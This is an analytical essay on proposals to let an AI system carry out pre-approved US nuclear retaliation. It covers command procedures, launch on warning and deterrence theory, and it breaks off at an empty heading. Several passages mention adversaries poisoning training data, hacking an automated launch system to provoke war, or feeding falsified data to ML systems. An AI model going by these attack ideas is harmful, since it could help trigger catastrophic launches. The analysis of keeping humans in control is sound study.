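# Predetermined AI Response Decisions in Nuclear Deterrence

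## The proposal, and how nuclear retaliation is ordered today

A predetermined response rule is a decision leaders make before any attack about which nuclear strike will follow a given kind of nuclear attack. The present debate over letting a computer carry out such a rule dates to August 2019, when the national security website War on the Rocks published *America Needs a "Dead Hand"* by Adam Lowther, then at the Louisiana Tech Research Institute, and Curtis McGiffin, a retired US Air Force colonel then at the Air Force Institute of Technology. Lowther and McGiffin (2019) argued that the United States may need an artificial intelligence system that detects a nuclear attack, matches it to a response the president has already approved, and directs the forces, all faster than people can. "Dead Hand" is the Western nickname for Perimeter, a Soviet system for launching missiles after the loss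 of the leadership, and has since become a general term for any system meant to ensure retaliation when leaders are dead or unreachable. In 2024, Lowther and McGiffin proposed a more detailed and somewhat different design.

*The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026) describes deterrence as preventing attack by ensuring that the attacker would suffer unacceptable harm in return. A first strike is a nuclear attack meant to avoid that harm by destroying the other side's nuclear forces or leadership before they can respond. A country that can still retaliate after a first strike has a second-strike capability. An attacker can eliminate that capability by destroying the country's weapons, or by killing or cutting off the leaders who can order retaliation. Strategists call the second method decapitation, and it can work even if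 many weapons survive. Having more missiles, or hiding them better, makes the arsenal harder to destroy but does little to prevent decapitation.

The United States spreads its nuclear weapons across intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) in fixed silos, missiles on submarines, and bombers. Their chances of surviving a surprise attack differ greatly. An attacker knows where the silos are, while bombers can leave their bases if a crisis gives some warning. Submarine missiles might survive an attack on US territory, so a president could decide to delay the response, as the Congressional Research Service points out.

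Nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3, consists of the sensors, people, procedures and links that carry warning to leaders and orders to forces. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) cites an estimate of 250 ground, space and airborne systems, many of which the Pentagon is now replacing. NC3 has to meet what US planners call the "always/never" requirement. Forces must always be able to carry out a president's launch order, whatever the conditions, and must never launch or detonate a weapon by accident or without such an order. Cortino and Murphy note that these two requirements are in tension. A system that acts sooner and consults fewer people makes it easier to carry out a launch order but harder to prevent an accidental or unauthorized launch.

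### From the sensor to the launch order

Lowther and McGiffin summarize the work of NC3 as detect, decide, and direct. The current American procedure follows that order, with people involved at every stage.

Infrared satellites detect the heat from a large rocket motor's plume soon after ignition. Ground stations pass the data to three command centres: the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) in Colorado Springs, US Strategic Command (STRATCOM) in Omaha, which is responsible for the nuclear mission, and the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon. Radar then provides a second check. According to *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025), five large radars in Greenland, Britain, Alaska, California and Massachusetts can see about 3,000 miles and would detect ICBMs roughly ten minutes after launch, depending on where the missiles came from. The military calls this use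 of two kinds of sensor "dual phenomenology". Because satellites detect heat and radars detect reflected radio waves, a fault or natural event that causes a false reading in one will probably not cause a false reading in the other.

*Nuclear Weapons Employment Policy, Planning and NC3*, a chapter of the Department of Defense's handbook on nuclear matters, divides the process into four steps. In surveillance, the sensors detect and report an event. In correlation, analysts combine those reports with intelligence. In warning, operators check what their screens show by speaking to the sensor sites. Assessment combines the sensor data with the judgement of the NORAD commander, who has to say whether an attack on North America is under way.

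A 2011 STRATCOM instruction, which the Nautilus Institute obtained under the Freedom of Information Act and which may since have been replaced, gives some detail about errors in missile warning. Hayes (2026), in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16 “Missile Warning and NUDET Detection Operations”*, highlights two passages relevant to any plan to speed up the process. The first concerns telling a missile from background noise such as aurora or solar glare, sorting threatening launches from harmless ones, and notifying the command centres. Each task produces some anomalous reports, at a rate that operators can adjust but never reduce to zero. The second concerns short-range missiles in regional wars. Because these missiles arrive so quickly, commanders there have adopted a policy of "assured" warning, under which they take the fastest report available and accept more false ones.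 Warning of an attack on the United States itself has to meet a much stricter standard.

The American military has faced shrinking warning time before, and it accepted more false alarms in exchange for faster warnings. This was tolerable because regional warning mainly serves to get troops under cover, so a false alarm does little harm. A system that had to recognise an attack on the American homeland sooner would face the same trade-off, but a false alarm could lead to a nuclear launch.

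The decision process begins with an emergency telephone conference. If the warning teams are confident enough in what they see, officers bring in more senior people until they reach the president. Robert Kehler, a former STRATCOM commander, told Knight-Boyle that this happens gradually when time allows, but that in a massive surprise attack the officer in charge at the Pentagon's command centre, or the STRATCOM commander, would probably bring the president in at once. Meanwhile, aides would try to move him to a bunker or an aircraft. When the president wants to discuss nuclear options, the emergency conference becomes a formal decision conference, and the STRATCOM commander would probably brief him on what he can order.

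The president alone decides whether to order a nuclear strike. No law requires him to consult anyone, and neither Congress nor the military can overrule him. Officers must refuse an illegal order, but the Congressional Research Service thinks doubts about an order's legality are more likely to lead to consultation and a changed order than to a refusal. President Truman's National Security Council made the president's sole authority official policy in 1948, and the Defense Department restated it in 2024.

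The president can choose from strike options prepared in advance. Each president issues or inherits written guidance on what nuclear weapons should achieve if deterrence fails. The defence secretary and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff turn it into more specific instructions, military planners choose targets and assign weapons to them, and lawyers check the plans against the law of armed conflict. The resulting options go into the "black book", which a military aide carries near the president in the briefcase known as the football. One former aide compared the simplified list to a Denny's breakfast menu. Planners keep the book up to date. If Russia dismantled some silos, for example, they would remove those targets from it. The president may also ask for something that is not in the book, but Knight-Boyle reports that planners can improvise only small strikes in the time a crisis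 allows. He may also do nothing and wait to see what lands.

American nuclear responses are already predetermined in this sense. But as far as the public record shows, no president has decided in advance which option to use for which attack, or whether to use any of them.

Direction, the last stage, is quick. The president proves his identity with a code on a card he carries, the "biscuit", and gives his order. The Pentagon's command centre turns it into an encrypted message of reportedly about 150 characters and could send it within a minute. Launch crews compare the codes in the message with codes in their own safes. A squadron of 50 silo missiles has five crews of two officers each, and the missiles launch if two of the five crews turn their keys. Silo missiles can launch about two minutes after the crews receive the order, and submarine missiles can launch after about fifteen. Nobody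 can recall the missiles after launch. If an attack has destroyed the ground centres, command can pass to aircraft, one type of which can launch the silo missiles itself. Command can also pass to what the Department of Defense calls the "thin line", a reduced set of links that must keep the president and commanders connected through every stage of a nuclear war.

The Congressional Research Service gives a flight time of around 30 minutes for missiles launched from Russian territory and half that for missiles from submarines near the US coast. It cites analysts who think the president would have less than ten minutes to absorb the information, review his options and choose. Sending the order to the silo force accounts for very little of the delay, so a faster system would have to save time in the assessment of the warning or the president's deliberation, the two stages that involve human judgement.

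### Launching before the explosions or after them

How much those minutes matter depends on when the country plans to launch. Launch on warning means launching when sensors report incoming missiles, before any has exploded. Retaliation after detonation, also known as riding out the attack, means launching only after confirming nuclear explosions on one's own territory. The United States has dedicated equipment for both: launch-detection satellites and radars, and a separate set of space-based sensors that report nuclear detonations.

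Under launch on warning, the silo missiles are useful only if they leave before the enemy warheads arrive, so the president has to decide within minutes, based on sensor data. He might even act on the satellite report alone, before radar has confirmed it. If he instead retaliates after detonation, the deadline for the silos has passed, and submarines at sea face no comparable deadline. The attack is also much easier to confirm, since an explosion is harder to mistake than a heat signature. However, the president may be dead or the links to the submarines may be down. If the president is dead, a prepared rule could supply the order that nobody is left to give, but its usefulness would come from surviving the attack rather than from speed, since a delay of an hour might not matter.

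American planning allows a president either to launch under attack or to wait, and people disagree about which it favours. Former defence secretary William Perry and his co-author Tom Collina, quoted by Knight-Boyle, argue that the whole structure pushes a president towards launching under attack. According to the Congressional Research Service, defenders of the option to launch promptly reply that the president can always wait for more information, that he and his advisers would be unlikely to mistake an ambiguous signal for an all-out attack, and that having both options strengthens deterrence.

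Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, was interviewed for *Strangelove redux* (Field, 2019) within two weeks of the 2019 article. He said that a country with a secure second-strike capability can probably cope with changes in the speed of attack, because it can always retaliate. He thought the US government was confident that it had this capability, and so was unlikely to build the system Lowther and McGiffin proposed. Their case therefore depends a good deal on whether that confidence is still justified.

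### The argument of 2019

Lowther and McGiffin think it is eroding because of what they call attack-time compression, the shrinking time between detecting an attack and its arrival. Soviet bombers of the 1950s would have taken hours to arrive. Land-based missiles cut that to about 30 minutes and submarine missiles to about 15, but American leaders still believed they could respond in time. Lowther and McGiffin doubt this will remain true, and they point to new weapons, most of them Russian. Hypersonic cruise missiles fly at five times the speed of sound or more, and a RAND engineer they quote puts the time from launch to impact at perhaps six minutes. Hypersonic glide vehicles launch on a ballistic missile, separate from it and then manoeuvre at close to twenty times the speed of sound, so their target is unclear until the last seconds. Stealthy cruise missiles fly low and take roundabout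 routes to avoid radar. An adversary might use such weapons at the start of an attack to knock out parts of the NC3 system, leaving the surviving leaders with confused or false information.

The problems in that list call for different remedies. An automatic response most directly addresses short flight times, since a missile that arrives in six minutes leaves too little time to respond after detection. Most stealthy cruise missiles fly below the speed of sound, but they can arrive undetected. Faster decisions don't help until a sensor has found the missile, so better sensors would do more against this threat. Tougher communications would do more to help the command system survive damage.

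Lowther and McGiffin consider three other options before turning to artificial intelligence. The first is for the United States to build a more robust second-strike capability and plan to absorb an attack before responding. It could, for example, put new ICBMs on roads and railways instead of back into the existing silos, which would be a large change to a modernisation plan that the article costs at $494 billion over ten years. Lowther and McGiffin grant that such a force could persuade an adversary that a first strike was not worth the risk. But they object that a first strike would kill many Americans and damage the arsenal and its command system, and that it might also wipe out the leadership.

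The deaths are a weaker objection to riding out an attack than they seem. An American launch would not stop enemy missiles already in the air. It might destroy some weapons the enemy had not yet fired, but it would not otherwise make the people under the incoming warheads safer. Both a fast system and a robust one can save those people only by deterring the attack beforehand. The possible loss of the leadership and the means to retaliate is a more serious difference between the two systems, because a force that rides out an attack needs surviving weapons and someone to command them.

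The next alternative is preemption. The United States would invest in intelligence about preparations for an attack and adopt a policy of striking first when an attack seemed imminent. The article calls this antithetical to American values but says it may be preferable to the destruction of American society. This option also depends on intelligence more than any other, because the president would act before the enemy had launched any missiles.

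The last of the three would put the adversary in the same danger. The United States would place cruise missiles or intermediate-range missiles near its rivals' borders and coasts, so that Russian or Chinese leaders had as little time to respond as American leaders do. Shared fear might then bring everyone to negotiate, as Lowther and McGiffin believe it did before the 1987 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up their intermediate- and shorter-range ground-launched missiles. They acknowledge that if one power, such as China, refused to take part, the result would be a race for the ability to strike first.

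The paper proposes artificial intelligence as "a fourth option". The president would decide ahead of time how to answer a given action, and the system would detect an attack, choose among the approved options and direct the response. As a hint of how this might work, the paper cites a programme at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, on software that reasons about how events fit together in context and time. The paper makes a weaker case for this option than its title suggests. It says that an algorithm learned to play Go through vast numbers of games, whereas nuclear war offers no such practice, and that a general system that learns may be far harder to design than a narrow one. It concedes that artificial intelligence may ease the shortage of time only "to a small degree", and still considers time compression a fundamental problem when a president has at most six minutes. It also says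 that artificial intelligence will not solve every problem and has failed many times, and that respected experts' worry that designers may lose control of what they build should not be dismissed.

They conclude that something must change, and that which course the country takes is not their primary concern. Field, understandably given the title, read them as clearly favouring the machine. Either way, they argue more fully that decision time is shrinking than that an automatic response is the best way to deal with it.

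### The mechanism of 2024

Five years later, Lowther and McGiffin, by then both at the National Institute for Deterrence Studies, made the recommendation more firmly in *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*, published in War on the Rocks. They argued that the need had grown because of China's expanding arsenal, Russia's invasion of Ukraine and its nuclear threats, and North Korea's build-up. They also described how the system would operate.

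Under the proposal, the president meets with advisers in peacetime, after the election, to go through a comprehensive set of scenarios in which an adversary strikes first. The president decides on a preferred response to each, and staff enter these decisions into the system. To give an invented example, a president might choose one option from the black book for a large attack on the missile silos and another for a single explosion over a naval base. The proposal is modeled on a Naval Postgraduate School scheme for controlling unmanned vessels, in which software interprets the sensor input while the top-level decisions come from planning done beforehand.

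The system has two modes. In manual mode, it processes warning data faster than current arrangements do, and once the president is in conference it shows him the response closest to his earlier decision, which he can accept or reject. Lowther and McGiffin say that the system is not a dead hand in this mode. In automatic mode, it detects the incoming weapons, matches the attack to the closest pre-selected response, and authorises the strike without a further order.

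To guard against error, several differently designed algorithms would perform each function that uses AI. All of them must agree before the data go forward, and if they disagree, a human must intervene. The article compares this with the "Swiss cheese" model of accident prevention, in which every layer of defence has holes but the holes do not line up. The comparison works as long as the algorithms do not share the same flaws. The article also cites the existing practice of checking satellite data against radar as a precedent.

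Finally, in a nuclear crisis the president could switch the system from manual to automatic and tell the adversary that the system will now respond to any strike on the United States. This announcement is meant to encourage restraint and give the crisis a chance to cool.

As described, automatic mode launches on warning, responding to incoming weapons without waiting for one to explode. The Soviet Perimeter system, by Field's account, checked for signs of a nuclear explosion as well as the loss of the leadership. The American design could in principle also require signs of an explosion. It would then lose the speed that was the original reason for building it, but it would still address the danger of decapitation.

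The article does not specify which human the system would consult when its algorithms disagree, how long that person would have to answer, or what happens if nobody does. Under a decapitating attack, the case a dead hand is meant for, there may be nobody to ask. The system would then either do nothing, and fail at its task, or act on a warning that its own algorithms disagreed about. Lowther and McGiffin also do not explain how the software would measure which scenario is "closest" to an attack that fits none of them. Kehler's experience suggests that this problem would come up. As STRATCOM commander, he sometimes ran his staff through situations outside their planning guidance because he did not believe planners would ever foresee everything. He told Knight-Boyle that people have to train themselves to react when they get it wrong.

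### Who decides in each version

Lowther and McGiffin described the machine's role differently in the two texts. In 2019 they distinguished their system from Perimeter by saying that it would go well beyond a dead man's switch and determine the response from "its own assessment of the inbound threat". In 2024 they presented a design that avoids giving artificial intelligence decision-making authority, and said they opposed using general artificial intelligence.

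The 2019 and 2024 proposals differ less than these statements suggest. The 2019 system would also have chosen from previously approved options, and the 2024 system in automatic mode also has to assess the threat. Retaliation requires deciding what to do if a certain kind of attack comes and judging whether such an attack is happening now. The later article gives the president much more say over what to do, through a conference, a set of scenarios and a recorded choice for each. In automatic mode, the algorithms still determine whether the attack is real and which kind it is, unless they disagree. The 2024 version should reassure people who worry mainly about a machine choosing the targets, but it changes less for those who worry about false alarms. The protection it adds against false alarms comes from requiring the algorithms to agree and from leaving the system on manual in ordinary times.

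Automatic mode would also differ from pre-delegation, an older arrangement in which a leader authorizes subordinates in advance to use nuclear weapons under stated conditions. A general with pre-delegated authority still has to judge whether the conditions hold, and can hesitate. In automatic mode, the president's standing instruction would take effect when the software found a match.

Manual mode raises a milder problem, automation bias, which Horowitz warned of in 2019. People tend to trust a machine's output and stop looking for its errors, and a president with only minutes to decide would see his own earlier choice displayed as the recommended one. Still, the manual proposal has a good deal in its favour. Lowther and McGiffin say that presidents take no part in the regular nuclear exercises and so would face the decision without ever having practised it, which they call "on-the-job training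 at its worst". A president who had spent some days on the scenarios would be better prepared. Any president willing to attend the meetings could get that benefit now, without artificial intelligence.

The 2024 War on the Rocks article acknowledges that some readers will find the pre-selection of responses in an automated system "a bridge too far" and may doubt that a president would agree to it. Lowther and McGiffin concede that these readers may be right under current conditions, but reply that nobody can know without experience of the arrangement. They also write that algorithms are only as good as their designers, and that a team of only programmers and mathematicians would build a deeply flawed model.

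### Four claims to test

The case for automatic mode rests on four claims, and each of them could be true while the others are false.

The case for the proposal depends on the current system being too slow. If enough American weapons would survive a surprise attack, along with someone able to order their use, a faster launch adds little to deterrence. Whether speed is lacking depends on flight times, which forces would survive, and whether command would survive with them. Much of this can be calculated.

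The adversary also has to believe that the rule will be followed. It cannot inspect the software, and a president who can switch the system to automatic can presumably switch it back. But the threat to retaliate may be more credible if carrying it out doesn't depend on anyone's resolve after a devastating attack.

The rule must also almost never trigger by mistake. In automatic mode, an error shared by all the algorithms would launch the missiles, whereas in manual mode a president could still prevent the launch. No nuclear-armed country has ever attacked another with nuclear missiles, so, as Horowitz told Field, an early-warning algorithm would have to learn entirely from simulated data.

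Rivals would also have to become more cautious. Lowther and McGiffin expect an announced dead hand to restrain an adversary in a crisis, which would serve strategic stability, in which no nuclear power feels pressure to strike first. But an adversary might instead interpret the switch to automatic as preparation for war, or try to blind the system's sensors. It might also install its own automatic system. A false alarm on one side could then trigger a launch, and the other side's system would launch in response.

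## Deterrence theory: whether an automatic threat deters better

Threats of nuclear retaliation are meant to prevent an attack. If the attack comes anyway, retaliating gains the victim very little and might provoke the attacker to fire the weapons it has held back. An attacker who understands this may doubt that the victim's leaders would retaliate. Deterrence theorists call this the credibility problem. Automatic mode partly addresses it, since retaliation would no longer depend on someone giving the order.

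Doubt that a leader would retaliate may be weaker in practice than in theory. *Nuclear Brinkmanship in AI-Enabled Warfare* (Johnson, 2023) cites McDermott and colleagues, who argue that the psychology of revenge explains why leaders readily commit to retaliation that looks irrational. An attacker who had just killed millions of people could not count on the survivors to weigh the consequences calmly. But after a single explosion at a remote base, a president would still have nearly the whole country to lose and might well hold back. An automatic response would therefore add most to the threat's credibility when the attack is small, which is also when launching without further thought could turn a limited war into an unlimited one.

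### Commitment and chance

Thomas Schelling, the economist whose *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) and *Arms and Influence* (1966) shaped much of deterrence theory, argued that people can strengthen a threat by giving up the freedom not to carry it out. An army that burns the bridge behind it cannot retreat, so an enemy who knows the bridge is gone has to expect a fight, unless the army can quickly build another. A predetermined response rule would bind a president in much the same way, provided that the adversary knows about it and the president cannot easily undo it.

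Schelling also argued that a threat can work without being certain. No leader can plausibly threaten to deliberately start a mutually destructive war over a distant city, but he can take steps, such as putting forces on alert, that raise the chance of a war nobody intends. Schelling called this "the threat that leaves something to chance". Both sides share the risk, and the one less willing to bear it backs down. If he was right, deterrence needs much less than a guaranteed response. A one-in-five chance of retaliation may be enough to deter a government that stands to lose its main cities.

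Schelling took the idea to its limit with an imaginary "little black box". Each day the box might start a war if a certain combination came up, and it would keep running until the other side met its owner's demands. Johnson treats the box as a forerunner of automatic launch and quotes Schelling's argument that the more automatic the device, "the less incentive the enemy has to test my intentions". The enemy gains nothing by waiting for the box's owner to lose nerve if the owner no longer makes the decision. Johnson adds in the box's favour that when the danger comes from something outside both leaders, the crisis is less of a contest of wills, and backing down may do less damage to a leader's reputation.

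The box is dangerous every day, whatever the enemy does, whereas Lowther and McGiffin's rule should be dangerous only after an attack. But if the rule can mistake a false alarm for an attack, it is also a little dangerous every day. A president who switched to automatic in a crisis would add a daily chance of war, much as the box does, but nobody would have chosen or know the size of that chance. Johnson concludes that in warfare shaped by artificial intelligence, the risks of leaving things to chance rule out any likely bargaining benefit. He acknowledges that his argument, like Schelling's, is mostly deductive because there is little evidence about how nuclear crises escalate.

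### Kahn's Doomsday Machine

Herman Kahn, a strategist at the RAND Corporation, imagined an extreme form of automatic retaliation in *On Thermonuclear War* (1960) to show what was wrong with it. His device, described in a passage that *Air Force Magazine* reprinted as *Herman Kahn's Doomsday Machine* (2014), would cost perhaps $10 billion and could destroy all human life. It would sit thousands of feet underground, connected to a computer and to hundreds of sensors across the United States. If, say, five nuclear bombs exploded over the country, the computer would trigger the device.

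In his book, Kahn says a deterrent should be frightening, inexorable, persuasive, cheap, not prone to accidents, and controllable, according to the Hudson Institute, the think tank he helped found. The machine does well on the first four, since no enemy could disable it or misunderstand what it would do. Kahn sets aside accidents caused by coding errors at the start, though he notes that they are an important technical matter.

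Kahn's main objection to the machine is the lack of control. He grants that it gives deterrence the best chance of working, but says that one must also consider what happens if deterrence fails. The machine then "kills too many people and kills them too automatically", and no one can intervene. Kahn thought that replacing the computer with human decision-makers would not make the idea acceptable, because no government would spend billions to give a few individuals such power over the whole world. He expected most leaders to accept even a large risk of surprise attack, or concessions close to surrender, rather than buy such a machine.

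The first half of Kahn's objection does not apply to the American proposal, which would launch a chosen strike at one enemy and would not end human life, but the second half does. Kahn also described a milder device, the Homicide Pact Machine, which resembles the proposal more closely. With this device, each side automatically destroys the other if deterrence fails. He thought it had many of the same drawbacks in a less extreme form, and considered it dangerous because some people no longer found it bizarre. The 2024 design is more flexible, because a president could select a limited response for a limited attack. But it is less cautious than Kahn's imaginary computer in one respect, because its automatic mode would act on the detection of incoming weapons, whereas Kahn's computer waited for several nuclear explosions.

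### Whether a rational leader can mean it

Philosophers have generalized the credibility problem by asking whether it can be rational to form an intention that would be irrational to carry out. Gregory Kavka's *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence* (1978) considers a leader whose sincere intention to retaliate would very probably prevent an attack, although retaliating would only add to the deaths. It seems right to form the intention but wrong to act on it. Kavka argued that a rational and morally good leader who sees this cannot form the intention, because he knows that he will have no good reason to act on it when the time comes.

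Kavka later posed the same problem without nuclear weapons in *The Toxin Puzzle* (1983). A billionaire offers you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon that will make you ill for a day. You will know whether you have the money before it is time to drink, and you can keep it without drinking. By the afternoon you will have no reason to drink. Since you can foresee this at midnight, it is hard to see how you could sincerely intend to do it.

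David Gauthier disagreed in *Deterrence, Maximization, and Rationality* (1984), arguing that one should judge the plan as a whole. He held that if intending to retaliate gives a better expected result than not intending to, even after counting the chance that the threat fails and the leader has to carry it out, then it is rational both to adopt the intention and to act on it if deterrence fails. He retreated from this in *Assure and Threaten* (1994), where he said that carrying out a plan is rational only if the person is still doing better than if he had never adopted it. Retaliation fails this test because a leader whose threat has failed is no longer doing better.

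An automatic rule avoids the dispute. Kavka's puzzle forbids outside arrangements like this, such as hiring someone to punish you if you don't drink, because they would make it easy to solve. A president only has to switch on a system now, without intending to do something irrational later. Whether he should is an ordinary question of benefits and risks. Gauthier's way of counting is still useful for it because it includes the cases in which the threat is carried out, and with a machine those include launches in response to false alarms.

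An automatic threat works only if the president cannot easily undo it. If he can cancel the launch in the minutes after detection, his resolve matters again and an attacker can gamble that it will fail. Removing that power, though, means nobody can correct a false alarm. Every override weakens the commitment somewhat. Lowther and McGiffin's design lets the president control the switch between modes but leaves open how far he could still intervene once an attack seemed to be under way.

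Johnson also raises a moral objection. Just war theory requires a proper authority to decide on war, and he argues that a fully automatic launch would violate this requirement. A defender could reply that the president exercised that authority when he approved the response in peacetime. This is a fair answer about the choice of response, but the president would not have judged whether this particular attack was real, and that judgement is a large part of deciding to go to war.

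### How much the rule could add

A simple condition shows where automation might make a difference. Let G be what an attacker gains from attacking, L what it loses if the victim retaliates, and q the chance of retaliation as the attacker estimates it. The threat deters the attack if

q × L > G

Retaliation requires enough nuclear forces to survive (with chance s), the command system to survive well enough to transmit an order (c), and someone to give the order (w). If each of these is the chance of success given that the previous steps have succeeded, then

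q = s × c × w

The numbers in this table are invented for illustration. In the first row, c and w are both 0.9. In the second, an attack on the leadership and its communications would probably succeed, so c falls to 0.1. In the last row, the command system is as good as in the first, but an attacker could nearly always destroy the weapons. The rule raises c × w to 0.97 in every row.

| Situation | s | c × w without the rule | q without the rule | q with the rule |
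|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure weapons, fairly secure command | 0.99 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| Secure weapons, vulnerable command | 0.99 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.96 |
| Vulnerable weapons, fairly secure command | 0.05 | 0.81 | 0.04 | 0.05 |

Raising the probability of retaliation from 0.80 to 0.96 would rarely change an attacker's decision. At 0.80, the threat already deters anyone whose gain is less than 80 percent of the loss from retaliation. The rule would affect only an attacker whose gain was between 80 and 96 percent of that loss. When the loss includes most of the attacker's own cities, it is hard to think of a gain in that range.

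When the command system is vulnerable, the rule matters much more. Without it, an attack becomes worthwhile once the attacker's gain exceeds only about 9 percent of the potential loss. This risk of decapitation is the best argument for automation. When the weapons themselves are vulnerable, the rule achieves almost nothing, because it does not raise s by hardening silos or hiding submarines. Launching on warning might save some of the silo missiles, but this matters only if the forces that would survive anyway are too few to retaliate effectively.

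The assumed rise to 0.97 is also generous. Automation removes the dependence on a living president, but the system still needs working sensors, computers and communication links, and it gives an attacker other targets. Johnson lists ways an adversary might stop it from launching when it should, including cyberattacks before launch, drone swarms, and data poisoning (corrupting the data that a machine-learning system learns from).

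The rule's value therefore depends on how much a country fears for its command system. In *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019) expect automation to appeal most to states that doubt they could retaliate without it. ChinaTalk's podcast *Nukes and AI*, with former US officials Pranay Vaddi and Chris McGuire, discusses why Russia needs an automated nuclear chain of command and the United States does not.

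### Whether a rival would believe it

In the condition above, q is the attacker's estimate, so a rule cannot deter an attacker who doesn't suspect that it exists. Lowther and McGiffin's president would therefore tell the adversary when he switched to automatic retaliation. A secret rule can still trigger retaliation, however, and the Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret.

An adversary has to decide whether to believe a leader who claims to have automated a nuclear response. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, give three reasons why this is difficult. A government will not show a rival its source code, because the rival might find a weakness in it. Leaders dislike giving up personal control over important decisions, so a claim to have handed over the most important one will sound doubtful. And if rivals find automated threats more frightening, a government can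 benefit from claiming to have such a system without taking the risk of building it. Rivals know this, so they will discount the claim.

Inspection would not completely solve the problem even if both sides allowed it. Unlike burning the bridge in Schelling's example, automating the response can be reversed, and a president could switch the system back to manual as soon as the inspector left.

Schwartz and Horowitz give several reasons why a rival might believe the claim anyway. Recent progress in artificial intelligence makes such a system technically plausible. A leader who announces it publicly risks his reputation, because a government caught bluffing will have trouble being believed the next time. Spies or intercepted communications may provide evidence. Schwartz and Horowitz also suggest that the claim will be more credible from an autocratic regime that distrusts its own military, or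 from a country that is losing a war and prepared to gamble. If so, a US president would be among the less convincing leaders to announce automatic mode.

Partial belief may be enough, and Schwartz and Horowitz think their survey of British politicians and citizens supports this. In the table's first example, suppose the rival thinks there is a one-in-four chance that the system is on. Its estimate of c × w rises from 0.81 to 0.85, and q rises from 0.80 to about 0.84. The country gets this benefit even if it is bluffing, but if it has actually switched the system on, it also bears the full risk of an accidental launch.

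### Attacks just below the trigger

When a state commits to respond to certain acts, an adversary can also infer which acts the commitment leaves out. If Kahn's machine responds to five explosions, an enemy might consider setting off four. *Arms and Influence* describes "salami tactics", in which an opponent wears down a commitment through a series of steps, each too small to provoke the response. An adversary facing an automatic rule might interfere with satellites, break into command networks, or use one small weapon in a place the rule doesn't cover.

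The president could still deal with whatever the rule doesn't cover, because the United States would have the rule in addition to its present options. This answers most of the worry, but an adversary may still take the published list of triggers as a list of what the United States really cares about. If the government keeps the list vague to avoid this, it loses some of the clarity that is supposed to make an automatic threat effective.

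The 2024 design has a less obvious version of the same problem. Its software would match an attack to the closest scenario, so the boundary between response and no response would depend on how the software measured closeness. An adversary trying to stay below that boundary could misjudge where it was, and even the designers might not know exactly. Horowitz and colleagues point out that systems built from fixed if-then rules often perform poorly in situations their designers did not anticipate, and that newer machine-learning systems can misread deliberately falsified data with high confidence.

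Schwartz and Horowitz warn that a third party, whether a country or a group, could also exploit that weakness by hacking an automated system to start a nuclear war between its enemies. Human commanders can be deceived too, but anyone trying to deceive a president risks the president telephoning the other side to check.

### When both sides adopt a rule

Kahn expected that the Soviet Union would hurry to build its own Doomsday Machine if the United States had one. He made this argument about a more ambitious version, the Doomsday-in-a-Hurry Machine, whose computer would enforce a list of acts forbidden to the Soviets. Each side would race to publish its list first. Kahn joked that the lists would almost certainly conflict because the first paragraph of each would probably forbid the other side to build a Doomsday Machine.

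This argument applies only to some rules. Two countries can each commit to retaliating only against a nuclear attack without their rules conflicting. If neither side attacks and both systems work, neither will launch, and each country may feel safer from decapitation. Rules that forbid other acts can easily conflict. One government might commit itself to a strike if foreign troops enter a disputed territory, while another has committed itself to one if those troops are kept out by force. Whichever government commits first puts the burden of backing down on the other, so both have a reason to hurry.

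Two rival systems designed only to retaliate could still start a war if either launched by mistake. Suppose each system has the same small chance, f, of a mistaken launch in a given year, and that the mistakes are independent. The chance of at least one mistaken launch is then 1 − (1 − f)², which is almost 2f. The consequences would also be worse than if only one side had automated. Leaders who detected a few missiles might wait, call the other capital, learn that the launch was an accident, and decide not to retaliate. An automatic system would detect a real attack, match it to an approved response, and launch. Having different algorithms check each other would not prevent this, because they would correctly detect the incoming missiles.

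Two governments could reduce the danger by agreeing that their systems will ignore small numbers of missiles, or will wait for confirmed explosions. But if the systems ignore small numbers, an attacker knows how many missiles it can fire without triggering an automatic response, and waiting for explosions gives up the speed of launch on warning. Each government would also have to trust the other's description of a system it cannot inspect.

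### Pausing, bargaining and ending a war

In *Salvific User Error: A Classical Take on AI and Nuclear Deterrence* (*Survival*, April–May 2026), Nathan Orlando, a political scientist at Benedictine College, argues for leaving the decision with people. According to a detailed summary by the Russian-language outlet RTVI, he draws on Schelling and Bernard Brodie, another early nuclear strategist, to argue that deterrence depends on time, communication and the ability to reassess a situation, all of which people provide. He also argues that apparent human flaws such as doubt, fear and caution help keep deterrence stable, and that in past false alarms some people prevented disaster by departing from their instructions.

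Orlando recognises that the main advantage of a dead hand is certainty, since retaliation would go ahead even if part of the command system failed. But hesitation makes people less likely to retaliate against an imaginary attack as well as a real one. A rule raises w in the earlier condition by removing hesitation in both situations.

Orlando thinks governments should urgently discuss a ban on launch decisions by artificial intelligence, though he believes nobody could guarantee compliance. He sees some benefit in this uncertainty, because an attacker who suspects that retaliation may be automatic, and free of human conscience, is less likely to attack. He compares the effect to the "madman theory", the idea that an enemy will be more careful with a leader who seems irrational enough to carry out a terrible threat. He still concludes that handing launch decisions to artificial intelligence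 would not make nuclear powers more secure.

These positions can be reconciled. If suspicion deters, a country that could plausibly build an automatic system gets some of the benefit without building one. But a rival that suspects the other side's missiles are under automatic control also has more reason to fear an accidental attack, and may put its own forces on higher alert.

Removing human judgement also affects what happens after the first exchange. Schelling argued in *Arms and Influence* that even a nuclear war could involve bargaining, because whatever a country has not yet lost gives it a reason to stop. Such bargaining requires each side to hold something back and to have someone who can offer terms. Schwartz and Horowitz note that nobody can reason or bargain with a computer as they can with a person. Horowitz and colleagues also note that automation can narrow leaders' options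 for controlling escalation. A president could preserve some room for bargaining by selecting limited responses in advance. But if the enemy fired again while the system was still on automatic, the system would presumably match the new attack to another approved strike, and a rival's automatic system would do the same.

Supporters of a dead hand can fairly answer that decapitation would already have removed the person who might bargain, so the rule gives up little chance of diplomacy. This supports a rule that takes effect only when the leadership is dead or unreachable, but not one that acts while a president is alive and able to communicate.

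### The effect on stability

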